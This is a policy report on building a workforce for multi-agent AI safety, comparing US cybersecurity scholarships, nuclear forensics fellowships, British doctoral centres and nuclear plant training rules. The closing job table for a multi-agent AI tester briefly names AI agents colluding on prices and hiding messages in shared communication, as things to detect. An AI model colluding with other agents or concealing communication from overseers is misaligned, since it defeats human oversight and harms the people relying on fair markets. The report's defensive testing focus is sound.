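OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, 2026), about six months after this student would begin. At the other extreme, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. By 2050, the student would have worked for about twenty years.

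The two dates refer to different events. OpenAI's date is its goal for a system that does AI research. The expert panel's date is for AGI, which by the panel's definition must outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is much harder, so both dates could be right. A beginner should probably worry more about OpenAI's date, because a system could take over most of a young researcher's work long before it could do everyone's.

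Short retraining for experienced people makes sense on either date. A language-model researcher who spends a few months learning about repeated games can contribute before March 2028 and, if automation is slow, can supervise others for decades. The same is true of a game theorist who learns to run experiments on language models.

Some subjects stay useful longer than others. A student who knows what would count as collusion, or how to build a realistic market and check whether a measure can be gamed, can guide either human trainees or AI agents. Skill with a particular programming library may not stay useful as long. Practice in management is also worthwhile, because for both of the failed papers in Kirgis's study, someone needed to tell the agent to stop, go back and try its better idea properly.

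Doctorates depend more on AI progress being slow, but universities can reduce that risk. A student could publish a benchmark or test environment in the first year instead of saving every result for a thesis, so that automated researchers would have a score to improve if they arrive early. Funders could support the later years even if the student's plan changes. If automation is slow, the same students become the supervisors the field lacks. Cancelling doctorates now would save little time if OpenAI meets its target, and could leave the field without new supervisors in the 2030s if it does not.

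Training large numbers of beginners mainly to run experiments that other people design is the hardest plan to defend. AI systems will do much of that work more cheaply if automation comes early, and if it comes late, the beginners will still need mentors and posts that the field does not have.

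## Scholarships repaid by government service in cybersecurity

A government that cannot find enough specialists can pay for students' degrees and require the students to work for it for a set time afterwards. The United States has done this in cybersecurity since 2001 through the CyberCorps Scholarship for Service. Unlike an AI safety fellowship, each scholarship carries this service obligation, so the programme is meant to fill posts as well as train people. It did so fairly reliably until 2025, when federal agencies froze much of their hiring.

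The idea for these scholarships goes back to a 1998 presidential directive, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) report *CyberCorps® Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026). The first 31 students enrolled in autumn 2001, and Congress wrote the programme into law in the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014. NSF runs it with the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. The programme's budget was about $63 million in fiscal year 2024 and $72 million in 2025. By October 2025 it had 5,341 graduates and 106 participating colleges and universities.

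### From grant to government job

NSF gives the money to universities, which choose the students. A university must show that it already teaches AI or cybersecurity well, for example through accreditation or an official designation. Outside experts usually review its proposal. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, which contains the current rules, allows a university to receive up to $2.5 million over three years.

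Universities select scholars on merit, without considering financial need. Scholars must be US citizens or permanent residents, study full-time and show a commitment to a career in cybersecurity. They pay no tuition and receive $27,000 a year for living costs as undergraduates or $37,000 as graduate students. They also get $6,000 a year for travel, books and training. Support lasts at most three years.

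If a university charges $20,000 a year for a two-year master's degree, each scholarship costs $126,000. The university can claim up to $12,000 more per student per year for staff and other expenses, which brings the total to up to $150,000 per student. At that maximum, a full grant would support 16 students.

Scholars do government internships in the summer. After graduating, they must work in government for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. The law directs at least 70 per cent of them to federal executive agencies. Congress, state and local governments and similar employers can take up to 20 per cent, and up to 10 per cent can teach cybersecurity at participating universities.

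Graduates have to find these jobs themselves, though OPM circulates vacancies and approves job offers. Agencies can appoint CyberCorps graduates without the usual open competition. Scholars must also attend a January job fair in Washington, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025).

A graduate has 18 months to start a qualifying job. Anyone who misses the deadline must repay the scholarship or have it converted into a federal student loan, with interest counted from the date of the award. NSF can extend the deadline for further study, military service or exceptional circumstances. It can cancel the debt only for death, permanent disability or extreme hardship. Between 2018 and 2025 it released 18 people from their obligations, 11 of them only in part.

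The deadline was a problem even before the freeze. University staff told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that a top-secret clearance could take up to two years. In GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022), officials said they were urging agencies to make tentative offers early so that clearance checks could begin sooner.

### How well it worked

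NSF reports that 95.3 per cent of graduates found a qualifying post. Of those who started their first qualifying post between 2015 and October 2025, about 82 per cent did so within six months of graduating. The 82 per cent figure excludes graduates who never found one.

The placement rate covers the programme's whole history, so one bad year barely changes it. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, estimates that the programme has about 450 graduates a year. If a third of one year's class found no job, the overall rate would fall by less than three percentage points.

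It is much harder to tell whether graduates stay in government. GAO's 2022 review checked the programme against 19 legal requirements and found that the agencies fully met 13 and partly met six. Officials confirmed graduates' employment only at the start and end of their service, although the law required proof every year. They relied on surveys to learn how long people stayed, but only 32 to 50 per cent of graduates replied. GAO concluded that nobody could tell whether the programme was keeping people there.

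NSF also had no plan for managing the programme's risks, so GAO identified 14 itself. One was that OPM struggled to keep up with agencies' growing demand for graduates. Three years later, the programme had more graduates than agencies were hiring.

The agencies accepted all five of GAO's recommendations but were slow to act on them. NSF (2023) issued a rule requiring graduates to document their employment every year. By April 2024, GAO had marked only one recommendation as complete on the web page for *Cybersecurity Workforce*. NSF now says it has a risk management process. OPM finished updating the student database in May 2025, too late to collect figures on length of stay for NSF's latest report, so NSF used surveys again.

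In the survey of people who had finished their service one to eight years earlier, about 48 per cent of the 440 who answered this question had left their first position within three years. The survey counted a move to a different position at the same agency as leaving, so it does not show how many people left government.

NSF reports that 72 per cent of supervisors rated the programme's graduates above other employees in similar positions. That is encouraging, but some of these graduates would have joined the government without a scholarship.

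### What happened when hiring stopped

Agencies' interest may already have been falling by the January 2025 job fair, before the change of administration. The fair drew 338 agency representatives, down from 426 the year before, while the number of students rose from 835 to 946.

In February, scholars began to receive notices cancelling their job offers. The agencies that sent them included NASA, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Defense Contract Management Agency (Defense One, 2025). The National Security Agency, which has hired more CyberCorps graduates than any other employer (846), also stopped hiring. Lawmakers warned in *Letter to SecDef re Cyber Service Academy* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2025) that the same hiring freeze would drive graduates of a similar Defense Department scholarship into private industry. That scholarship costs the department more than $100,000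 per student per year.

Current students lost internships as well. Many participants told CyberScoop that they regretted signing up. In summer 2025, 27 universities gave research placements to 76 of their own scholars who still had internships to complete. NSF stopped enrolling new scholars that autumn and resumed in January 2026.

No agency seems to have published the number of graduates who lost offers or are still looking for a post. At 450 graduates a year, the classes of 2025 and 2026 would total about 900 people. They are applying to a government that had lost more than 16,500 IT staff since January 2025, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. Those departures may eventually create vacancies, but too late for graduates whose deadlines come first.

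CyberScoop reported that during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, OPM promised to work with NSF on a "mass deferment" once the shutdown ended. It is unclear whether they ever granted one. OPM also told MeriTalk that no scholars had yet gone into repayment, which was not very reassuring because someone who graduated in May 2025 has until November 2026 to start work. A deferment would give graduates more time, but they would still owe the money if no job appeared.

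OPM also pointed graduates towards state and local government. But the law limits placements in state and local government, Congress and some research centres to a combined 20 per cent. If officials apply that limit to each class, only about 90 of 450 graduates could take such jobs.

Some federal hiring has continued. CISA, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, collected CyberCorps graduates' résumés until 6 January 2026, according to its *Scholarship for Service (SFS) Post Grad*. In April, OPM began recruiting cybersecurity specialists, including CyberCorps participants, through Tech Force, its scheme for hiring technologists for two-year terms (MeriTalk's *OPM Opens Applications for New Cybersecurity Role*). Tech Force aims to hire about 1,000 people. By May it had hired about 200 across all its specialities, but only around ten had started work.

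Scholars commit to working for the government without a guarantee that any agency will hire them, so the programme supplies people only while agencies are hiring. If hiring stops, graduates are left with a six-figure debt because of a decision they had no part in.

Some penalty is necessary, since students could otherwise take the money and go straight to a technology company. But graduates with a good company offer can repay the debt, so it is hardest on those who have no offer and cannot. This would matter even more in AI, where companies such as Anthropic pay high salaries. Graduates good enough to get a senior research post there within a few years could repay $126,000 with little difficulty.

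### The move into AI

In 2022, Congress asked NSF to study a separate service scholarship for AI. NSF delivered its report in August 2024, then widened the existing programme and renamed it CyberAICorps. NSF published the first call for proposals under the new name in February 2026.

Universities can now choose between two focus areas. In one, scholars take at least four cybersecurity courses and two AI courses, and learn to use AI to defend computer systems. In the other, they take at least four AI courses and two cybersecurity courses, and learn to protect AI systems from attack. Scholars in both owe government service in AI or cybersecurity.

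On 28 July 2026, NSF announced the first 14 universities to receive CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service grants. If each received the maximum, the grants would total $35 million. MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards* describes projects on detecting threats, responding to attacks, digital forensics and building AI systems that can withstand attack.

The new programme could train some of the security specialists that multi-agent research needs. It is less likely to produce someone who can tell whether pricing agents are colluding, because neither focus area requires game theory or economics. A university could add those subjects, since the six-course requirement leaves room in most degrees.

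### What it would take to supply multi-agent researchers

The most important condition is that the jobs exist before the students enrol. AI security institutes are the obvious employers. A student who starts a two-year master's degree in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2029, after the next presidential election, so an official's assurance today means little unless an agency has set aside money for the post. This is easier in a small field, since an agency could reserve posts for ten multi-agent specialists but hardly for 450 cybersecurity graduates. Ten would be a large addition to a core of 20–25 full-time equivalents.

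Government research laboratories might also suit these graduates. By October 2021, 24 per cent of placed graduates had gone to national laboratories and federally funded research centres, and 64 per cent to executive agencies. But in 2022, GAO was still examining whether the law allowed scholars to work at the research centres. Congress would need to settle that before anyone designed a research scholarship around placements there.

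The programme would also have to support more doctorates. From 2018 to 2025, about 55 per cent of its graduates earned master's degrees, 40 per cent bachelor's degrees and 3.5 per cent doctorates, or about 16 doctorates a year across all of cybersecurity. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the programme may be missing an opportunity if agencies want more people with doctorates. The present mix suits research engineers and security specialists better than the theorists and experimenters who design new studies. The programme's three years of support is also too short for most American doctorates. Under the present rule, extending support to five years would require five years of service, which many good students might refuse.

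NSF told GAO that most participating universities could not expand because they were severely short of cybersecurity faculty. Multi-agent safety has far fewer teachers than cybersecurity, so the option of repaying a scholarship by teaching would be especially useful there. It would make sense to let more than 10 per cent of multi-agent scholars take it, because each one could train others.

Nationality rules would exclude much of the available talent, including most of the Cape Town fellows. Permanent residents can accept a scholarship, but GAO found that most agencies hire only citizens. Permanent residents who accept one therefore risk having to repay the money even when the government is hiring normally.

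Finally, the contract should say what happens in a hiring freeze. The 18-month clock could stop automatically until the freeze ends. If the freeze lasted more than, say, a year, graduates who could show they had applied for government posts might instead serve at a university or a nonprofit that tests AI systems, so the public would still get the work it paid for. Congress would probably have to change the law, because the current list of eligible employers includes few nonprofits and allows university posts only for teaching cybersecurity at participating institutions.

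CyberAICorps's Innovation Track could help before any of this changes. It offers up to $500,000 over at most three years for new teaching in AI or cybersecurity, and students who take the resulting courses owe no service. NSF has already paid to develop six courses on AI and security, including one on AI alignment. A university could apply for money to develop another on the security of interacting agents, and teach it whether or not the government was hiring.

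## Public funding of doctorates in small safety specialities

The cybersecurity scholarships produce hundreds of graduates a year, few of them with doctorates. Multi-agent safety needs far fewer people, but many of them need a research degree. Nuclear forensics is closer in size to multi-agent safety. Its practitioners analyse nuclear material to work out where it came from, either after police seize it from smugglers or after a bomb has exploded.

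Nuclear forensics draws on radiochemistry (the chemistry of radioactive materials), geochemistry, nuclear physics, engineering and materials science, so no single university department trains people for all of it. In the United States, nearly all the work takes place at a few government laboratories. GAO's *Nuclear Forensics* (2009) cites a 2008 survey that found 247 people directly involved at eight national laboratories, spending an average of 10 per cent of their time on it. That is about 25 full-time equivalents, roughly the size of the core of multi-agent safety.

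### From a shortage to a number

*Nuclear Forensics*, published in February 2008 by the American Physical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, gave the first estimate of the shortage. Their working group counted 35 to 50 scientists in the field at the national laboratories, at least ten fewer than routine work required. It expected between a third and a half of them to retire within 10 to 15 years, and about a third of those in their forties to move to other work within ten. An emergency would require two or three times the existing staff. The group considered that unrealistic and argued for an increase of 50 per cent.

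The group concluded that the laboratories needed at least 35 new scientists with doctorates over about ten years, or three to four a year. It did not show its calculation, but a rough version is easy to reconstruct. Expanding a staff of between 35 and 50 people by half would take about 18 to 25 new scientists, and replacing those who retire would take another 12 to 25. The total is 30 to 50, before counting replacements for anyone who changes jobs, so 35 was a cautious estimate.

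Universities could not supply them. Only seven still offered graduate programmes in radiochemistry, and four of those had only one faculty member left. Together they awarded fewer than six radiochemistry doctorates a year, and hospitals, power companies and universities also wanted those graduates.

In October 2008 a panel advising the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also arrived at about 35. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the panel was made up of professors and current and retired laboratory scientists, and it wrote eight months after the societies had published their figure. GAO found that the panel had not fully assessed supply or demand. The panel's leader told GAO that the real need could be significantly different, and that modern laboratory equipment would make the shortage less acute. The panel had also assumed that half of new graduates would go to the national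 laboratories, but at one university the last nine graduates had all gone into the nuclear energy industry.

In the next review of the field, *Nuclear Forensics* (2010), a US National Research Council committee agreed that skilled staff were "too few" and "spread too thinly". But it set no target for new doctorates. It asked the government for a workforce plan, stable funding and research interesting enough to occupy people between emergencies.

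The 35 was therefore an informed guess by people who knew the laboratories. Only about eight months after the societies' report, Congress passed a bill requiring a research plan for nuclear forensics, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The estimate was good enough for deciding roughly how large a programme to start, but officials later also used it to decide when to stop.

### What the government paid for

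DHS began its training programme in 2008. The U.S. Congress put it into law in 2010 through the Nuclear Forensics and Attribution Act, calling for a "vibrant and enduring academic pathway" from undergraduate to postdoctoral study. The National Research Council's *Assuring a Future U.S.-Based Nuclear and Radiochemistry Expertise* (2012) describes what students and universities received.

| Stage | Support and first year | What it offered | People or awards in a year, about 2012 |
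|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | Summer school, 2010 | Up to six weeks of lectures, laboratory work and field trips | 10 |
| Undergraduate | Scholarship, 2011 | 9–12 weeks of research at a national laboratory | 5 |
| Mostly graduate | Summer internship, 2008 | 8–10 weeks at Livermore or Los Alamos | 10–15 |
| Doctoral | Graduate fellowship, 2008 | Tuition, a stipend and two 10-week laboratory internships | 22 |
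| Postdoctoral | Fellowship, 2009 | Three years at a national laboratory | 12 |
| Junior professor | Faculty award, 2010 | Up to three years of money for salary, travel, research and equipment | 6 |
| University | Education award, 2009 | Shared-cost grants for courses, new faculty and facilities | 7 |

The stages were well matched in size. If a doctorate takes about five years, 22 fellows produce about four graduates a year. Twelve three-year postdoctoral posts produce four openings a year. Both figures match the target of three to four hires. I don't know whether this was planned, but a fellow who finished had a reasonable chance of finding a suitable post open. Fellows needed such a post because they had to work for two years at an Energy or Defense Department laboratory or a federal agency.

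The awards for professors and universities are especially relevant to multi-agent safety, which is also short of supervisors. A doctoral fellowship is of little use in a department whose only specialist is about to retire or leave. Faculty awards went to people with less than six years on the tenure track, who could go on supervising for decades. In 2008 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, gave a larger award of $450,000 a year for three years to a radiochemistry professor at Washington State University.

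Undergraduates received less support than the law allowed. According to the U.S. Congress' *United States Statutes at Large*, the Act provided for scholarships of up to four years, with a summer at a laboratory where possible, but the DHS scholarship was a summer placement for five students a year.

There was some evidence that short courses could recruit people. DHS modelled its summer school on two that the Department of Energy had funded since the 1980s, which together took 24 students a year at a cost of about $500,000. One of them, at San José State University, had 167 graduates between 1997 and 2010, of whom 42 went on to graduate study in nuclear chemistry or nuclear engineering. If a quarter of the students at both schools went on to such study, the schools would produce six entrants a year at about $83,000 each. The cost of each extra entrant would be higher, because some students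 already intend to make a career of nuclear chemistry before they attend.

Officials did little to coordinate these programmes. In 2009 GAO found that DHS had not coordinated its efforts with the Energy Department's summer schools or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's grants. In 2012 the National Research Council still saw no coordinated pattern of support. It thought all the federal programmes together had only modestly slowed the decline in people entering doctorates in nuclear chemistry and radiochemistry.

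The laboratories also often hired inorganic and physical chemists and trained them on the job. This worked, although laboratory officials told GAO that a doctorate in radiochemistry was the best preparation. The Council objected that people trained in other disciplines were unlikely to become the professors who train the next generation of radiochemists. Multi-agent safety could face the same shortage of professors if it relied entirely on retrained language-model researchers.

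### Did it meet the target?

DHS stopped recruiting fellows in 2015 because it believed it had met its goal of 35, according to the National Academies' *Assessing U.S. Nuclear Forensics*. In 2012, DHS had expected 15 to 20 doctoral fellows and 15 postdocs to complete the programme by fiscal year 2015. If that forecast was right, it could have reached 35 only by adding the two groups together, and a fellow who went on to a postdoctoral post might have been counted twice.

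The final count of doctorates was better. The fellowship closed in spring 2021 after supporting 45 students, of whom 40 earned doctorates, according to *National Nuclear Forensics Expertise Development Program*, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). That completion rate of 89 per cent is high for any doctoral programme. The total also exceeded 35, although it took about 13 years instead of ten. OMB lists a few fellowship awards as late as 2019, probably renewals for students who had started before recruitment stopped.

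The societies had asked for 35 people hired by the laboratories, but DHS's panel defined success as 35 scientists trained. The panel assumed that half of graduates would go to the laboratories, so 35 doctorates would supply only 17 or 18 staff. The service obligation should have raised that share, and the National Academies' committee says the fellowship produced many specialists for the laboratories. OMB's figures do not show how many, or how many stayed after their two years. The programme met its target for doctorates, probably late, but the published totals do not show whether it met the original target for staff.

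DHS gave the National Academies two reasons for the decision to stop: it had reached a milestone that it wrongly attributed to the Academies, and one graduate had been unable to find a job in nuclear forensics. The committee found the decision surprising. It pointed out that an employer might turn down a particular graduate for many reasons, and that a modest oversupply of new people is appropriate anyway. It also warned that on-and-off funding signals to students and professors that the field is "a risky career choice".

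The more basic mistake was to treat a continuing need as a one-time need. To stay the same size, a group has to recruit each year its size divided by the average number of years people stay. For example, a group of 40 people who stay for ten years on average needs four recruits a year for as long as it exists. If it hires four a year for a decade and then stops, it starts to shrink the following year. The societies had anticipated this. They asked for a programme that would produce three to four doctorates a year for the first ten years "and to maintain skilled personnel level thereafter", but the second part of the request seems to have been dropped.

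By 2023 DHS's support had shrunk to three research awards, which together funded six graduate students and six undergraduates, compared with 22 fellows in 2012. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 had by then moved several of DHS's responsibilities to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons. Nuclear News' *University of Florida–led consortium to research nuclear forensics* (February 2023) reported that NNSA had selected a team of 31 scientists and engineers from 16 universities. Forensic Magazine's *University to Lead $25 M National Consortium on Nuclear Forensics* puts the project's value at $25 million and reports that the project will also train people. The National Academies had advised NNSA to fund individual fellowships and professors as well as consortia, so that talented people outside the chosen universities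 could also enter the field.

### Should fellows owe government service?

The National Academies' committee also advised NNSA to drop the work requirement if it revived the fellowship. The committee did not want the agency to have to find every graduate a government job, and it thought radiochemists would tend to stay in nuclear work anyway. DHS's experience supports the first reason. The programme promised to turn students into government specialists, so one person's unsuccessful job search could look like a reason to close it.

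However, an agency that pays for a doctorate has an understandable interest in getting some work in return, because employers compete for these graduates. In 2012 the National Research Council estimated that the United States would need 306 more nuclear chemists and radiochemists with doctorates over five years, because of retirements and growth in medicine. That is about 61 a year, compared with the three or four sought for nuclear forensics.

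As an exception, the committee thought a work requirement might be appropriate for computational nuclear engineers, because technology companies such as Google and Microsoft offer them good jobs. Multi-agent researchers are in a similar position, so by the committee's reasoning a work requirement may suit them better than it suits radiochemists. I think that is right only if the agency has reserved posts for them, which the cybersecurity scholarships did not do.

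### The safeguards initiative

NNSA began a similar effort in 2008 for nuclear safeguards, the inspections and measurements by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully. NNSA's Next Generation Safeguards Initiative had a subprogramme to attract, train and retain specialists, and to encourage Americans to work at the IAEA. New specialists were needed because, according to a 2010 projection, more than 80 per cent of the safeguards experts at US national laboratories would retire within 15 years.

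According to figures that NNSA gave the National Research Council in June 2012, the initiative had paid for more than 350 internships at the laboratories, reached more than 500 university students through new courses and short programmes, and funded over two dozen graduate and postdoctoral fellowships. That is up to about 14 internships for every fellowship, a much broader base than in nuclear forensics. The breadth suits safeguards work, which needs a wider mix of people. One course at Brookhaven National Laboratory, for example, was open to graduate students in international relations as well as science and engineering. Governance researchers in multi-agent safety could also benefit more from a short placement than from a technical doctorate.

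All of these figures measure what the initiative offered, and none shows how many people the laboratories or the international agency hired. A student who held two internships could be counted twice, and one who attended a short course may never have thought about safeguards again. NNSA also set up a professional network for new permanent staff, so the laboratories must have hired some people. Judging the initiative would require knowing how many former interns took permanent safeguards jobs, how many were still in them a few years later, and how those numbers compared with retirements. The forensics programme's target was imperfect, but outsiders could at least check the programme's results against it.

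### Doctoral centres for safe AI in Britain

British Nuclear Fuels Limited, an employer then owned by the government, helped pay for research training by supporting the creation of the Centre for Radiochemistry Research at the University of Manchester in 1999. By the time of the National Research Council's study, the centre had an annual budget of about £2.8 million. The wider British nuclear industry was estimated to need 1,000 graduates a year at all levels, 700 to replace retirees and 300 for growth in waste management and cleaning up old sites.

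For AI, Britain relies on centres for doctoral training. A centre recruits a group of students each year for several years, teaches them together and usually funds each for four years. In 2019, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, put £100 million into 16 AI centres with room for about 1,000 students, or about £100,000 of public money per student and about 60 students per centre. One was the centre for Safe and Trusted AI, run by King's College London and Imperial College London.

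In October 2023, UKRI announced £117 million for 12 more centres, an average of just under £10 million each. One of these, at the University of York, studies how to keep autonomous systems, such as robots and vehicles, safe throughout their working lives. Its first students started in 2024.

York's programme is too new to have results, since a student who began a four-year doctorate in autumn 2024 will finish in 2028. The London centre's first students began in 2019 and should have finished by now. The share of graduates who still work on safety would be a useful measure of success, but there seems to be no published figure.

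Nobody seems to have counted how many of the centres' projects concern interacting agents. King's and Imperial both have long-established research on multi-agent systems, so the London centre could well have produced some. York's subject is closer to single-agent safety, although driverless vehicles have to interact with one another. A centre that trains 60 students over its whole life would produce two or three multi-agent specialists if their share were 4 per cent, my rough estimate for technical AI safety research, and 12 if it were 20 per cent. That difference matters a great deal to such a small field, and the centres could find the actual share by classifying their thesis titles.

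### A number, money for each stage and an employer

The nuclear forensics programme had a stated number of people to train, money for every stage from undergraduate to professor, and employers who expected to hire the people it trained. The British AI centres fund the doctorate itself generously, but they mostly lack a stated number of people to train, employers who expect to hire them, and money for the stages before and after the doctorate.

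UKRI's 1,000 places are the number of students it would fund, whereas the nuclear forensics figure is an estimate of how many people the work would take. Without an estimate of that kind, a centre cannot tell whether two multi-agent students are too few or too many, and its managers will naturally follow the interests of its current professors. An estimate for multi-agent safety would have to be cruder than the one for nuclear forensics, but still worth making, provided that whoever makes it states the result as a yearly rate, says whether it means graduates or hires, and revises it regularly. The National Academies' committee wanted NNSA to reassess its own needs every year.

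Funding for the stages before and after the doctorate is the easiest part to add. The Cooperative AI Foundation's first two doctoral cohorts had 30 fellows, not far short of the 45 in nuclear forensics, but no postdoctoral posts were set aside for them. UKRI could attach a few postdoctoral fellowships to a centre and offer awards to young professors who agree to supervise multi-agent theses.

Getting an employer to commit is harder. The forensics programme involved 11 laboratories, which already employed people to do the work and took fellows as interns during their doctorates. A laboratory often had two chances to see a fellow's research before they applied for a post. AI centres also have partners in industry and government, but offering a placement or a guest lecture does not commit a partner to hiring anyone.

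Even the laboratories' commitment depended on budgets for other work. In May 2008, Livermore cut about 500 technical staff because it expected less money. Nine of them worked part-time on nuclear forensics but mainly supported nuclear weapons. An official who led NNSA's forensics programme later complained to the National Academies that "Everyone wants to buy wine by the glass", meaning that agencies would pay a laboratory to analyse a sample but not for the staff and equipment it needed between samples. An AI security institute could create the same problem if it commissioned a study of interacting agents after each incident but employed nobody to work on them the rest of the time.

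Exelon, an American power company, made a firmer commitment when a radiochemist with 30 years' experience at its Three Mile Island plant announced his retirement. His manager got permission to hire a replacement a year early, and the radiochemist and his replacement worked side by side until he left. The company paid two salaries for one job, and in return it kept much of what he knew. A government institute could do something similar when a multi-agent specialist plans to leave for a company, although it is unlikely to get a year's notice.

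The commitment need not be large. Suppose an institute promised two new posts each year, lasting three years each, to people with doctorates on interacting agents. A centre would need to admit only two doctoral students a year in this field, which means supporting eight at a time if each takes four years. Once the scheme was fully running, the institute would employ six of these researchers at a time.

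## Legally required training and shared definitions of competence

An employer can break a promise to hire trained people when money runs short, but this is harder when the law forbids it to operate without them. The American nuclear power industry built a national training system within about seven years of a serious accident, and a federal rule later made the training compulsory.

### Training after Three Mile Island

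On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators mistakenly thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. A presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It found that the operators' training may have been good enough for normal operation but had left them unprepared for a serious accident. Since that training met the government's standard, the commission criticised the standard too. It recommended that operators train at accredited institutions.

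In December 1979 the US nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates plants, circulates lessons from their mishaps and helps its members train staff. Its accrediting board first met formally in August 1983 and approved five training programmes at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, according to *Training and Qualification*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

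Congress wanted something more binding, and a law of January 1983 gave the NRC twelve months to issue regulations or guidance on training. When the agency's staff proposed a rule in 1984, the industry replied that it would "destroy industry initiative" because companies would do no more than the rule required. The commissioners sided with the industry by three votes to two (Lochbaum, 2016, *Nuclear Worker Training*). In March 1985 the NRC endorsed INPO's accreditation and agreed to impose no new training rules for two years if the companies kept their promises.

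The president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) said he would publicly name any company that missed its deadline. A senator had also introduced a bill to set up a government training academy. By September 1985 INPO had created its own National Academy for Nuclear Training, and within five months it had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued the NRC because Congress had asked for requirements and the agency had only published a policy. A federal appeals court agreed in 1990. The commissioners rejected their staff's next draft as "highly prescriptive". In April 1993, nine years after Congress's deadline, they issued the present rule, 10 CFR 50.120.

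*Implementation of Commission Action* (Bahadur, 1993) sets out the final rule and the NRC's reasons for it. The NRC expected the rule to require no changes to accredited programmes and to add no costs for the companies that ran them. The rule therefore cannot explain the growth in training, most of which had already happened. The accident, the threat of regulation and an industry body willing to embarrass its members did more to drive that growth. The rule mainly made the training harder to abandon later.

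### The five steps

The rule covers nine kinds of staff, including shift supervisors, chemistry technicians and maintenance workers, while control room operators have a separate licensing rule. The rule requires a process called the systems approach to training instead of listing subjects to teach. The American armed forces had used this process for more than 20 years. It has five steps, shown here with an invented example about a leak of cooling water.

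1. **Analyse the job.** The plant works out what each employee has to do and what that person still needs to learn. A shift supervisor, for instance, must recognise a leak.
2. **Set objectives.** The supervisor should be able to identify a leak within five minutes when the pressure and water-level readings seem to disagree.
3. **Teach.** The trainee studies how water behaves as pressure falls, then practises in a simulator.
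4. **Test the trainee.** The instructor runs a leak that the trainee has not seen before.
5. **Revise the training.** If supervisors pass the test but struggle with a real leak, the plant changes the course or the test.

A plant can comply by keeping its training programme accredited, or by running an unaccredited one that follows the five steps and passes inspection. An employee who already has the necessary skills does not have to take the course. The same exemption would suit an economist who moves into AI safety and needs to learn about language models but not repeated games.

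The first step can produce very long documents. Lochbaum notes that the NRC's catalogue of what reactor operators should know and be able to do has nearly 5,100 items for one common type of reactor and nearly 7,000 for another. Operators also return to a classroom or simulator every sixth week.

Companies have to find teachers before they can train anyone else. In ANS Nuclear Cafe's *INPO certifies Southern operator training*, a spokeswoman for Southern Nuclear said the company had hired instructors up to three years before accreditation so that the maker of its new reactors could train them first. The owner of Palisades, a closed plant in Michigan, needed accredited training before the plant could receive fuel again. World Nuclear News' *Palisades training centre gains INPO accreditation* reports that more than 50 senior trainers supported over 178,000 hours of instruction there.

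### Did the training make plants safer?

Lochbaum considers the training of nuclear workers much broader and better than it was before 1979. He was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, which makes his praise somewhat more credible. He mostly discusses simulators, which many plants used to lack, and exam questions that require candidates to apply a principle instead of defining it. Between 85 and 89 per cent of candidates passed the NRC's written exams over a ten-year period, but pass rates depend on the difficulty of the exam as well as the teaching.

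Lochbaum also describes six later events that poor training made worse. In one, a company had stopped training workers for certain refuelling tasks, and years later untrained workers failed to properly reattach a reactor vessel's head.

It is harder to say how much of the better record since 1979 came from training. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations, found that most investigators blamed a combination of faulty equipment, inadequate training, poor design and inadequate procedures. The industry and its regulator then worked on all four. While INPO accredited plants' courses, it also inspected the plants and spread lessons from accidents. One accident is too few to estimate a rate from, so several decades without another are weak evidence about any single cause.

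Between 1985 and 1987, NRC staff observed accreditation visits and audited programmes at eight companies, mainly to see whether they followed the five steps. This evaluation can show that companies trained people as they had promised, but not that the training reduced mishaps. Comparing the sites accredited first with those accredited later might have shown more, although the best-run plants were probably among the first. The nuclear case is therefore strong evidence that outside pressure can make an industry train its people, but much weaker evidence about how many accidents the training prevented.

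### Writing down the job

The nuclear companies could take the first step because they already employed shift supervisors and knew roughly what the job involved. Few employers could similarly describe the job of testing groups of AI agents. Cybersecurity had this difficulty too, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a common vocabulary for cybersecurity work called the NICE framework.

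The framework (NIST Special Publication 800-181) describes work in short statements of the tasks a worker does and the knowledge and skills those tasks require. NIST's *NICE Framework Components* (2025) contains 942 task statements, 631 knowledge statements and 538 skill statements. It combines them into 41 work roles in five categories, including investigation and protection. An employer can use a role to write a job advertisement, and a university can use it to check what a course leaves out.

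NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), the latest edition, added a role for people who manage security risks from suppliers. The role came with 35 new statements and shows which knowledge and skills each task requires. The table below applies the same format to a multi-agent AI tester. It is an illustration and not part of the NICE framework.

For example, a multi-agent AI tester would check whether AI agents that are acceptable on their own cause harm when they interact, and would report the results to developers, auditors or regulators.

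| Task | Knowledge | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate what the agents would earn under competition and under perfect collusion before running them | Knowledge of repeated games and models of demand | Skill in computing equilibria |
| Give the same job to one agent and to a team, and compare the safety of the results | Knowledge of how responsibility gets lost in groups | Skill in designing controlled experiments |
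| Make one agent break a pattern and measure how the others respond | Knowledge of the difference between collusion and poor learning | Skill in replaying a simulation from a saved point |
| Search the agents' messages and shared files for hidden communication | Knowledge of ways to conceal one message inside another | Skill in analysing large logs |
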